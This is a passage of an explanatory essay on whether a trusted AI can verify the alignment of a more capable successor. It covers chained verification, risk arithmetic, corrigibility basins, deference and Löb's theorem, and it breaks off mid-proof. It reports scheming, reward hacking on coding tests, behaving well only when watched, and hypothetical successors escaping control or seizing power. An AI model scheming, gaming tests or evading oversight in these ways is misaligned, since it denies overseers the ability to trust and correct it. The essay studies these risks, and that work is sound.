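# Verifying a Superhuman Successor's Alignment with Less Capable Aligned AI Systems

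## What it means for a weaker AI to vouch for a stronger one

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Most of its working methods depend on people being able to judge a system's output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. Raters who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will teach the model the wrong thing, and every rater might be in that position with a system far beyond human ability.

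One proposal is that developers would first build a system of roughly human ability that they have good reason to trust, then have it do much of the work of judging whether the next, stronger system is safe to deploy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute model this in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last and with fixed abilities once released. Many copies of Agent N work alongside human researchers to align Agent N+1. The result is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

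Agent N is the verifier and Agent N+1 is the successor. Verification becomes hard when Agent N is about as good as a human expert and Agent N+1 is better than Agent N or any human. Neither the verifier nor the people working with it can then check the successor's reasoning by redoing it, and the successor may understand the examination better than its examiners do.

### Alignment, scheming and the capability gap

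OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a research team, frames the alignment problem as how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Scheming is a narrower problem. Bowkis and colleagues count an agent as scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. An agent that behaves well during training to gain power later would qualify, but the definition does not require that particular plan.

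A verdict of "not scheming", even a correct one, also leaves room for a good deal of other bad behaviour. The usual example is reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tries to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default. A model can do that without any long-running secret aim. "Not scheming" is therefore a weaker verdict than "aligned", because a successor could earn it and still cut corners on work that matters.

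The capability gap is how much more capable the successor is than the verifier. The plan rests on keeping this gap small, in the hope that Agent N can still do whatever new research Agent N+1 requires. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an actor's capability frontier as the most powerful system it has built, and its safety range as the level of capability it knows how to make safe. Very roughly, solving alignment means keeping the frontier below the top of the safety range all the way up to superintelligence. The verifier's work is supposed to extend the range before the frontier moves. But capability isn't a single number, and a successor that is modestly better on average might be far better at the one skill that matters, such as recognizing when it is being tested.

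A false acceptance is the approval of a flawed successor or a flawed piece of alignment research. It can put a misaligned system to work with real powers, and the decision may be irreversible. The opposite mistake, rejecting a safe successor, wastes time and money.

### Where the plan came from

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed the idea in 2022 as a minimal viable product for alignment. He doubted that people could count on solving the whole problem themselves, and suggested a smaller target: an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. It would not need to surpass the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also would not need perfect alignment or access to the open internet. Leike recognized the main drawback, which is that a system that can do alignment research is probably close in design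 to one that speeds up AI development in general.

OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme in July 2023. Its new Superalignment team, under Leike and the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. The company set a deadline of four years and promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then. It described three pieces of work for the first automated researcher:

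- a training method that still functions on tasks people find hard to evaluate
- automated searches for problematic behaviour and problematic internals
- a stress test, in which researchers deliberately train misaligned models and check that their methods catch the worst of them

Leike explained the reasoning that year as replacing one problem with an easier one. He said nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, but aligning the next generation of models was substantially easier.

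The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024). About 25 people remained to be reassigned. Half a dozen sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to the promised share of computing power and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said the company had never settled how to count the 20 percent. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The episode is evidence about how a company under commercial pressure treats such a promise, but it is poor evidence about whether the plan can work, because nobody tried it at the intended scale.

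Leike has since moved to Anthropic and still supports the idea. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that researchers do not have to align superintelligence directly; they only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

Estimates of how near that is depend partly on figures that the laboratories report about themselves. Anthropic says that its Claude models write about 80 percent of its code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) and "lead" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Code is only part of research, as Kwa (2026) points out, so the 80 percent figure overstates how much of the research AI has taken over. In the one substantial outside check, the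 nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found benchmark scores growing at about 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, mostly because of AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

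### Three questions about a verifier

Suppose Agent N examines Agent N+1 and approves it. Three conditions determine whether anyone should rely on that approval, and each can fail independently.

The verifier itself may not be trustworthy. A scheming Agent N could hide an alarming result or steer the research away from methods that work. Bowkis and colleagues require that the initial agent, Agent 0, is not scheming, so people have to establish this without a trusted AI to help them. Leike thinks they can, because human researchers can read and understand the work of a human-level researcher. That is plausible for a single experiment but less obviously true for thousands of experiments a week.

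An aligned verifier may still be unable to tell a safe successor from an unsafe one. Suppose, for illustration, that one successor in ten is scheming, and the verifier approves 95 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the schemers. Out of 1,000 successors, it approves 855 safe ones and 20 schemers, so the chance that an approved successor is scheming is 20 in 875, or 2.3 percent. If the schemers are better at hiding and 80 percent of them are approved, that chance rises to 80 in 935, or 8.6 percent, which is only slightly below the 10 percent chance before verification.

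A verifier's risk estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 5 percent of the cases it rates at 5 percent risk turn out badly. In the example with the skilful schemers, a verifier that still believed it caught four schemers in five would be poorly calibrated, because it would report a risk of 2.3 percent when the real figure was 8.6 percent. Even a perfectly calibrated verifier can be useless. If 10 percent of successors turn out badly, a verifier that reports a 10 percent risk for every successor is calibrated but can't tell the safe ones from the dangerous ones. This is why Bowkis and colleagues ask for an assessment that is calibrated and also shows low risk.

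The least dangerous of these failings is a lack of ability that Agent N recognizes and reports. If Agent N says it cannot find a way to align Agent N+1, developers can hold the successor back, assuming they are willing to. False acceptance happens when Agent N lacks the ability and nobody notices, including Agent N. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on this case, in which the research looks compelling but contains critical errors, and everyone is left confident.

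Calibration is also hard to check. Unlike a weather forecaster, who makes hundreds of predictions and learns the next day how each turned out, a verifier judges only a handful of model generations, and a bad outcome may appear only after deployment. Researchers can partly make up for this by training models to be misaligned on purpose, as OpenAI proposed in 2023, and counting how many the verifier catches. The count is informative only to the extent that these models resemble a more capable system that starts scheming on its own, and nobody has such a system to compare them with.

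### What the verifier has to work with

The verifier is weaker than the successor, but it has more control over its tests than most human examiners do. It can run the successor as often as the computing budget allows, in any situation it invents, and restart from the same state each time. Leike describes this kind of automated auditing as the best overall measure of alignment available, though a very imperfect one. An auditing agent takes a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript.

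Agent N can also inspect the successor's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, and the internal activity they produce on a given input. Agent N would still have to know what a lie looks like in that activity to recognize one. But this access gives it evidence other than the successor's own account of itself.

The training data are a third, underrated resource. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's researchers found that much of the model's tendency to notice when it was being tested came from one dataset. They removed the dataset, and the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. A verifier that can examine the successor's training data may find what caused a problem, which behaviour alone would not show.

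Agent N can also supply a large amount of labour, because developers can run many copies at once on different parts of the problem. But copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so a thousand approvals are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions. People also remain part of the process, and their review could become a bottleneck if copies of Agent N produce thousands of pages of alignment research. The Next Web reports that human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it.

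The verifier may well run short of time. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when a model takes on a large share of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and in turn speeds up the one after it. Each round therefore leaves less time to verify a new model before it starts helping to build its replacement. Faster verifiers offset some of this, but whether they offset all of it depends on how much of the checking still has to wait for a person or for an experiment that can't be sped up.

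### Why good behaviour in tests does not settle the matter

Even with so much access, thorough testing isn't enough to justify deploying the successor, because the behaviour of interest would occur in situations that nobody can safely set up. Suppose the worry is that Agent N+1, once in charge of a data centre's security, would use the position to escape human control. Putting it in charge would test this directly, but if the worry is right, the test would itself cause the catastrophe. A mock data centre is safe, but the successor may act differently in a real one.

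Most fields of research can tolerate imperfect tests because later experience corrects the mistakes. When an experiment contradicts a theory in physics, for example, physicists revise the theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't safely rely on this kind of correction, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

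A scheming successor poses a further difficulty because it has a reason to behave well exactly when it believes someone is testing it. In the invented example, if every schemer and 95 percent of the safe successors pass, the chance that an approved successor is scheming is 10.5 percent, slightly higher than before the test. The verifier may even reveal the test itself. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves its evaluation in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test can see the name, a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Subtler clues might leak through channels that no human reviewer would think to check. In a footnote, OpenAI's 2023 announcement lists models' inability to detect and undermine supervision during training among the assumptions that could stop holding.

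This may not matter much for present systems. Leike reports that Anthropic's models improved markedly on automated audits over six months of 2025, and his best guess, based partly on inspection of their internals, is that awareness of being tested accounts for only a small part of the gain. That is decent evidence that the tests measure something real. But he also describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Bowkis and colleagues similarly observe that today's models often state a bad intention outright in their written reasoning, or deceive in ways that are easy to spot.

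So far, people have been able to check the tests against their own reading of the model's work. That check weakens with a successor beyond human ability, and Leike compares what is left to improving a score on an evaluation "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". The verifier must rely on proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of the successor's internals. It must then judge how much these show about what Agent N+1 would do with real power, without being able to give it that power to find out.

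## Passing trust from each generation to the next

The plan to have each generation of AI check the next is structured like a proof by induction. A mathematician can prove that every whole number has some property by showing that the first number has it and that whenever one number has it, the next does too. In this plan, the first case is Agent 0, which people examine themselves. The general step is that a trustworthy Agent N can tell whether Agent N+1 is trustworthy and will honestly report what it finds. If Agent 0 is trustworthy and the general step holds for every generation, people can eventually trust systems that no person could have examined.

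The chain can fail even if no agent is scheming. Suppose Agent 3 is honest but poor at weighing evidence. Agent 2 could correctly report that Agent 3 is not scheming, and Agent 3 could then approve a dangerous Agent 4 in good faith. Bowkis and colleagues allow for this in a footnote. If developers plan to use the next agent for alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether anyone will be able to judge that agent's research well enough to reach a calibrated verdict on its successor. Agent N therefore has to assess how well the next agent can evaluate the one after it, which is harder than ruling out a hidden objective.

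Small steps are meant to keep that job within Agent N's reach. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher whose 2025 proposal was one of the models for the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, gives an example based on project length. Developers start with an AI that can do what a top researcher would do in three months. It builds and checks one that can do six months' work, which builds and checks one that can do a year's. Seven doublings lead from three months to 32 years, and no system has to judge a project more than twice as long as those it can do itself. Clymer is willing to bet that ten copies of the three-month system could together check a six-month project. That might be wrong for work that doesn't divide well, where the last month makes sense only to someone who has followed the first five.

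### How risk adds up along the chain

Each step of a mathematical induction is certain, but a verifier can only show that each link in the chain of trust probably holds, and the chance of a failure somewhere grows with every link. If each link has a 2 percent chance of failing, ten links all hold with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. For all ten to hold 95 percent of the time, each link could fail only about 0.5 percent of the time. These per-link figures assume that every earlier link held. They no longer apply after one failure, because a scheming Agent 4 has no reason to report honestly on Agent 5.

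The result also depends on whether the links fail for the same reasons. Suppose all ten verifiers rely on the same test, which has a 2 percent chance of not working at all, and nothing else can go wrong. Then either all the links hold or they all fail, so the chain holds 98 percent of the time. Shared methods are therefore not always bad for a chain, but they do prevent a later generation from catching what an earlier one missed.

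Taking smaller steps reduces the risk from each capability gap, but it also requires more steps, each of which can fail. In a simple hypothetical model, developers have to cover a capability distance D in n equal steps, and each step fails with probability a + c(D/n)². The constant a is the risk that comes with a step of any size, such as a bug in the testing code or a training run that goes wrong unexpectedly. The second term is the risk from the capability gap. Multiplying the failure probability by the number of steps gives the expected number of failures, na + cD²/n, which is lowest when n = D√(c/a).

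With D = 10, c = 0.01 and a = 0.0025, the best number of steps is 20:

| Number of steps | Risk per step | Expected failures | Chance that every step holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.25% | 0.2125 | 80.5% |
| 10 | 1.25% | 0.125 | 88.2% |
| 20 | 0.50% | 0.10 | 90.5% |
| 40 | 0.31% | 0.125 | 88.2% |
| 80 | 0.27% | 0.2125 | 80.8% |

Going from 10 steps to 20 helps because the gaps were too wide, but going from 20 to 40 does harm because the fixed risk has started to dominate. With 80 steps, the chain is about as fragile as it was with five.

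Small steps help only because of the squared term. If the risk rose in proportion to the gap, splitting the distance would leave the total risk from gaps unchanged, and the extra steps would just add fixed risk. The case for gradual progress therefore assumes that doubling a gap more than doubles its risk. This is plausible, since a verifier can probably follow a successor slightly ahead of it but might be unable to follow one that is far ahead. The fixed risk would not fall to zero even if the successor were an exact copy, and formal logic limits how far a system can verify its own reasoning. In this model, cutting the fixed risk to a quarter and adjusting the number of steps would halve the expected failures.

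Developers also can't always choose the size of a step. A new training method may produce a large jump that nobody planned, and a company racing its competitors may not want to stop 20 times.

### The basin of corrigibility

So far the risk has stayed the same at every link, but it could easily rise or fall along the chain. Suppose it starts at 2 percent and halves with each generation because each verifier is better at the job than the last. A ten-link chain then holds about 96 percent of the time, and adding links barely changes the figure. If the risk instead doubles each time, because successors become harder to understand faster than verifiers improve, even a five-link chain holds only 49 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement about this plan is over which case is closer to the truth.

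The main argument that the risk falls comes from *Corrigibility* (2017) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps its overseers find out whether they built it correctly, fix their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control, and helps ensure that its successors do the same. Most agents, he writes, would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so if an agent has learned a distorted version of what people want, the distortion will persist, or grow as each successor copies it imperfectly. A corrigible agent would prefer to build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it has only a rough idea of those preferences, it knows that the overseer would want that idea to improve.

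Small errors should therefore shrink from one generation to the next. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that designers only have to start somewhere inside the basin and later systems will move towards the middle. He also says corrigibility suits an inductive argument because verifiers would not have to track every slight drift in an agent's values, only whether it had drifted so far that it stopped helping to correct the drift.

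The argument is stronger for some kinds of corrigibility than for others. Christiano warns that an agent that accepts correction only because it currently shares its overseer's long-term goals could become an adversary if those goals diverge slightly. He wants an agent that accepts correction because the overseer wants it to. He grants that some small changes to a mind would move it away from corrigibility, so designers have to choose kinds of agent for which the likely errors are harmless. He describes his account as informal and somewhat simplified.

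In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen objects to the image of a basin. He takes it to be an abstract description of how engineers improve a design by testing it for problems, working out their causes and designing fixes. Corrigibility matters because an agent without it would generally have an incentive to interfere with this process. If Gillen is right, corrigibility keeps the agent from resisting repair, but someone still has to find and understand the fault, whereas a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl without help. A corrigible Agent N that misunderstands its own flaws could sincerely try to remove them and still pass them on to its successor.

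### From corrigibility to good deference

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research tries to address this difficulty in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He uses "deference" to mean having AI systems do virtually all the work of building aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. He agrees that corrigibility isn't enough for this. The AIs must also be wise and competent enough to avoid catastrophic choices, and their wisdom and competence must improve as their capabilities grow.

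Greenblatt says that AIs are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems they create are more so. A perfectly obedient system could still fall outside this basin if it can't tell good alignment research from bad. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how easy it is to get into. If it did not exist, people could still hand over other tasks to AIs, but they would need another way to keep successors trustworthy.

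His analysis sets aside much of the verifier's problem. He assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming and other things that would make tests badly misleading, such as sabotaged training data, outsiders hijacking the AI, and the AI acting differently because it notices a test. This makes the remaining risks easier to see. An AI with no hidden agenda might still do careless work on questions where nobody can check the answer, or drift into strange beliefs after months of talking mostly to copies of itself.

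### What the first trusted system must be like

People must be willing to rely on some system before the chain can start, and Clymer sets out two conditions for handing a task to AI agents. The capability condition is that the agents are better than the people they replace at everything the task involves, including anticipating threats and noticing where they might be wrong. The trust condition is that the agents are about as safe as they appear to be and will remain at least as safe as those people throughout the task.

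Developers could check the agents' capability much as an employer would, by questioning them at length and watching them do ordinary work. They could also test how the agents handle a long project by removing a year or two of research from the training data and asking the agents to rediscover it. This test is expensive but easy to score.

Trust is harder to establish, because a capable schemer would pass all of these tests. Clymer mainly argues that agents that behave well on similar tasks, and are not faking, have no obvious reason to change when the real task begins. But if the task amounts to years of human work, developers can't run many tests that resemble it. The agents would have to keep testing one another as the work grew, and they would have to fail in different enough ways that some would notice when others went wrong. A society of identical copies might not meet this requirement,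 since one persuasive bad idea could convince all of them.

Both conditions compare AI agents with the people they would replace, so they become easier to meet as human oversight weakens. Clymer imagines agents that carry out 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 20 years of work a day, and a person who approves it all can't really be reviewing it. Replacing that person might well improve safety, but the arrangement could still be very dangerous, because an overseer who can't keep up is a low standard to beat.

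Greenblatt's more concrete target is a situation about as acceptable as having a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers do the work. The AIs should match top human experts in safety research and strategic judgement, and probably in philosophy, since much of the work involves confusing questions. They should accept shutdown and modification through an official process, and not seek power for themselves. If they had a long time to reflect on their situation, they should still endorse these commitments.

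They would also have to stay this way at scale. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. Three months at that speed would give each copy more than 12 years of experience, far longer than most tests could cover. He guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting an AI to match the experts safely for about a month, because such an AI could then work on extending the period.

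Greenblatt mostly rejects the common worry that human experts disagree too strongly about AI risk for matching their judgement to be enough. He thinks the judgement of most thoughtful people in the field would be good enough, though mistakes might make the work several times slower, and that the AIs could pursue several competing strategies in parallel. Working in parallel would help where experiments can settle the disagreement, but it would help less if the dispute is about whether a particular successor is safe to deploy, since the AIs would still have to choose one answer.

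The first generation does not need every ability. In Greenblatt's version, for example, people could keep control of strategy until a later generation was good enough to take over, but not for long, because human thinking would soon be far too slow.

### Why he would hand over early

Greenblatt recommends handing over to AI systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy, rather than waiting for more capable ones. He expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme, and people can more easily judge their work during training. Weaker systems are also easier to contain before the handover and have a harder time seizing power if people have wrongly judged them trustworthy.

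Greenblatt answers the usual argument for waiting, that smarter AIs would work faster, by saying that the minimum system would already be very fast and that speed is not the bottleneck. If people need a few months to prepare a safe handover, it matters little whether the AIs afterwards work 20 times or 500 times as fast as humans. The first trusted AIs can also decide later whether to hand over to stronger ones, with more time to think about it than people have.

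This advice is sound only if the minimum capability needed for deference is reasonably low. Deference might require an AI that learns from limited experience as efficiently as the best human experts. Such an AI could train on far more experience than anyone gets in a lifetime and soon become superhuman in most fields. Greenblatt guesses that this ability isn't necessary, but he isn't confident. If he is wrong, there may be no stage at which a system is capable enough to rely on and still weak enough for people to examine properly.

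### What it costs to stay in the basin

Alignment work takes effort that developers could have put into making AI more capable. Greenblatt calls this extra effort the "deference-goodness tax". It is the research needed to keep AI at a given capability level inside the basin, as a percentage of the research needed to reach that level. The tax could be close to zero if people find methods that carry over to stronger systems, or it could be far above 100 percent. If staying in the basin took ten times as much work as advancing capabilities, the tax would be 1,000 percent.

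He expects it to shrink eventually, partly because AI labour would be plentiful by then and alignment research benefits more from additional thinking, relative to computing power, than capabilities research does. But the AIs may misjudge how much alignment work is enough and do too little of it.

In practice the tax has to come out of lead time, the time before some outside danger arrives, such as a less careful developer catching up. Greenblatt estimates that, given a good start, the AIs would have a pretty high chance (">90%?", with his question mark) of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. At 50 times human speed, a month gives each copy about four years of working time. The AIs might also gain more time, for example by coordinating with rivals or helping other developers adopt better safety methods.

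The estimate is a personal judgement, not a calculated figure, and it covers only what happens after a good start. If the chance of a good start were 70 percent and a bad start always ended badly, a 90 percent chance of success after a good start would give an overall chance of 63 percent. Greenblatt thinks that for a careful developer with months of lead time, most of the remaining risk comes from scheming, which he has set aside. By the earlier arithmetic, a 90 percent chance of success over ten generations would require each link to fail only about 1 percent of the time. That is hard to believe if every successor is as difficult to judge as the last, but more believable if the basin is real and later links become safer.

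Outside pressure also weakens the chain, even when every verdict is correct. Greenblatt accepts that building a system too capable for anyone to be confident of its alignment may sometimes reduce overall risk, because a rival's system would be worse. Developers might then deploy Agent N+1 even though Agent N correctly reports that it cannot vouch for its successor.

### The first generation that could seize power

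Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that small steps in capability can hide a decisive change in circumstances. The earlier AIs are too weak to take control from people, so people can recover from their mistakes. At some point, a new AI is the first that could take control. Developers have tested their methods only on AIs that couldn't, and if the methods fail on this one, nobody gets to try again.

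A long run of successes may provide very little evidence about this link, which is a problem for the inductive argument. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a line of AI systems is waiting for an opportunity to seize power. Nine generations that are too weak to do so would behave well whether they were loyal or waiting, so after nine clean records the chance would still be 10 percent.

Gradualists reply that weak schemers would not be so disciplined. They would misjudge their chances or reveal themselves in their reasoning, and developers would find out while the stakes were still low. If each waiting generation had a 20 percent chance of giving itself away, nine clean records would reduce the 10 percent to about 1.5 percent. This reply is good as long as slips are reasonably common and developers respond by finding the cause. It gets weaker as the systems become more capable, and weaker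 still if developers just train away each slip, because that could teach a schemer to hide better.

Yudkowsky also raises a version of the objection that involves no waiting or deceit, which Christiano discusses in a postscript. An AI that seemed corrigible below human level might reconsider the principle behind its good behaviour once it became more intelligent, and reach a conclusion nobody foresaw. Christiano doubts this because he expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons rather than be a principle it re-examines. He also argues that it is fairly easy to predict whether a person would object to being misled, and that this gets easier with intelligence. But a smarter AI could predict the objection and not care about it. His reply works for an AI that is already trying to do what its overseer prefers, which is what the verifier has to establish. Christiano concedes that an AI could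 learn corrigible reasoning that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

Gradualists also argue that an AI's power to take over depends on its opposition. Agent N+1 would face many copies of a trusted Agent N that are nearly as capable and control the computers it runs on. Greenblatt mentions that aligned, roughly human-level AIs might be able to keep a superhuman one under control. If the capability gap stays small, the defenders grow stronger along with the system they are guarding, and the point at which an AI could take over might come much later than it would if humans were the only defenders.

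Someone still has to trust the defenders, however. Under full deference as Greenblatt defines it, people no longer have any real control over the AIs they rely on, and would be in trouble if those AIs turned out to be seriously misaligned. People would cross into that position at the start of the chain, when they hand over to the first trusted system. This may be the best place to do it, because that system is the weakest in the chain and people can still follow much of its work. But humans would then have to verify the most dangerous link themselves, perhaps in a hurry, with help from AIs they do not yet fully trust.

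A single bad link can matter more than all the others combined. If nine links each fail 2 percent of the time and the crossing fails 20 percent of the time, the whole chain holds about 67 percent of the time. Making the other nine perfect would raise that only to 80 percent, so taking smaller steps elsewhere would not help much. Whoever judges the system at the crossing needs grounds for trust other than how earlier systems behaved when they had less power, such as an understanding of how this system makes its choices.

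## Trusting an agent whose actions cannot be predicted

If a successor is better than its verifier at choosing actions, it will make some choices that the verifier would never have thought of. The verifier therefore can't list all of the successor's future actions and check them for harm, which would be the most direct way to establish trust.

The point comes from fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, opens with a recollection by the novelist Vernor Vinge. He once tried to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but still has to come up with the character's ideas.

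A companion article, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, makes the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. If one of its programmers could have predicted its every move, that programmer could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. To write a program that played better than any human, the programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves.

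The principle fails in very simple domains. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can surprise a good player with a better move. A reader's comment on the Arbital article objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and arrive at its exact moves. That person would be running Deep Blue very slowly, though, and Arbital's wording covers only prediction without a machine's help.

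Agent N can run the successor in tests, but it can't test every situation that the successor will meet. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that if a "parent" agent could check what its successor would do in every scenario, the parent would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter than the parent in any way.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives. Even if the proof is right, it does not rule out predicting the outcome of those actions.

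### Predicting the result without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had written the procedure it used to search through possible continuations of the game. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, calls this a "well-justified but abstract belief". As a chess program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result.

Arbital illustrates the difference between predicting an agent's moves and predicting the outcome with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next. If there are 20 legal moves, an observer who knows nothing about chess might assign 5 percent to each. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. On every turn, the observer has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but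 should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly. The observer's expectation about the result therefore comes from knowing how each player chooses its moves, not from the predictions of single moves.

If RandomBlue makes a move that an observer thought unlikely because it looked poor, the move probably is poor, but if Deep Blue makes the same move, the observer has probably missed something, and Deep Blue's opponent should become more worried.

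When Agent N+1 does something that Agent N would never have considered, the likely explanation depends on whether Agent N+1 is aligned. An aligned agent has probably found a better way to help, while a scheming one has probably found a better way to get what it wants. Confidence in Agent N+1's ability strengthens both conclusions but doesn't help to choose between them.

A verifier could easily know that a successor is capable without knowing its aim. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could reasonably infer that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, without any idea what the electricity was for.

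### Beliefs that cover every action

The verifier therefore needs a general belief about the successor, such as "whatever it does will serve the goal", rather than a specific one, such as "it will do this, and this is safe". Yudkowsky's rule is that an agent should refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, the logical expressions "for every" and "there is". Vingean reflection is his term for reasoning about a mind under this restriction, including one's own future mind.

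Programmers already establish general facts of this kind about simple systems. In the MIRI agenda's example, existing verification techniques could ensure that a military drone always obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an AI general in charge of an entire war would be a different problem, because it would have far more freedom to come up with unexpected strategies.

Expected utility maximization, the usual mathematical account of rational choice, is little help in deciding whether to trust such an agent. It scores each option by how good the results would be on average. The obvious way to score the option "build this successor" is to work out what the successor would do in each situation it might face and add up the results, but this requires the predictions that Vinge's principle rules out.

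*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) therefore studies agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors, a model that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A proof can cover infinitely many cases without examining any of them. Engineers also use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. *Vingean Reflection* concedes in its abstract (reproduced in MIRI's *New report*) that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defends the model as the best available for abstract reasoning about a successor.

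### An agent that acts only on proofs

The model starts with a formal theory, T, which consists of a fixed list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is the usual example. A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by one of the rules. A simple program can therefore check a proof without using the meaning of its statements.

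The agent has a goal, G, and takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G. Building a successor is also an action, so the agent may build one only if it can prove in T that doing so leads to G.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call agents "tiling" if they will approve the construction of very similar agents, because the design then repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose the proposed successor has the same goal, theory and rule as its parent, and is smarter only because it finds proofs much faster, including many that the parent would never find. One would expect the parent to approve this successor easily, since both work the same way.

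Logicians write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. If φ is "the tank will not overflow", then □φ is about whether a proof of φ exists in T, not about the tank. T can express □φ because a proof is a list of symbols, any list of symbols can be encoded as a number, and T is a theory about numbers.

The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G. The parent can establish this by reading the successor's program.
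2. So, for every action b that the successor takes, □(b leads to G).
3. So, for every action b that the successor takes, b leads to G.
4. So building the successor leads to G, provided that it does no harm when it takes no action.

The reasoning respects Vinge's principle, since it never mentions a particular action. But step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 alone. The parent has to get from "T proves that b leads to G" to "b leads to G" inside T, because it acts only on proofs in T. So it needs T to prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true"). The parent doesn't know which actions the successor will choose, so it needs this for every action, and an agent that may have any goal needs it for every φ.

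People who trust T will think it obvious that □φ → φ is true for every φ, but T can't prove this.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any theory T that includes basic arithmetic, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

If T proves φ, then it trivially proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Löb showed that T proves this conditional only for statements it already proves. This is surprising, because a careful person might say of an unsettled statement, "I don't know whether this is true, but if I ever prove it, it will be." *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains the result as meaning that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it has already proved that statement.

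For any φ, the proof uses a technique of Kurt Gödel's to construct a self-referential sentence L, which T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ in symbols. The proof also relies on two facts about T. If T proves both A and "if A, then B", then it proves B. If T proves A, then it also proves □A, because checking a finished proof is a routine calculation. T can prove both facts about itself.

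Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T can then reason like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. Since L is equivalent to □L → φ, there is also a proof of □L → φ.
2. If there is a proof of L, there is also a proof of □L, because checking the proof of L is a calculation.
3. Joining the proofs of □L → φ and □L gives a proof of φ. So if T proves L, then T proves φ, or □L → □φ.
4. By assumption, □φ → φ. So □L → φ.
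5. But L is equivalent to □L → φ, so this is a proof of L.
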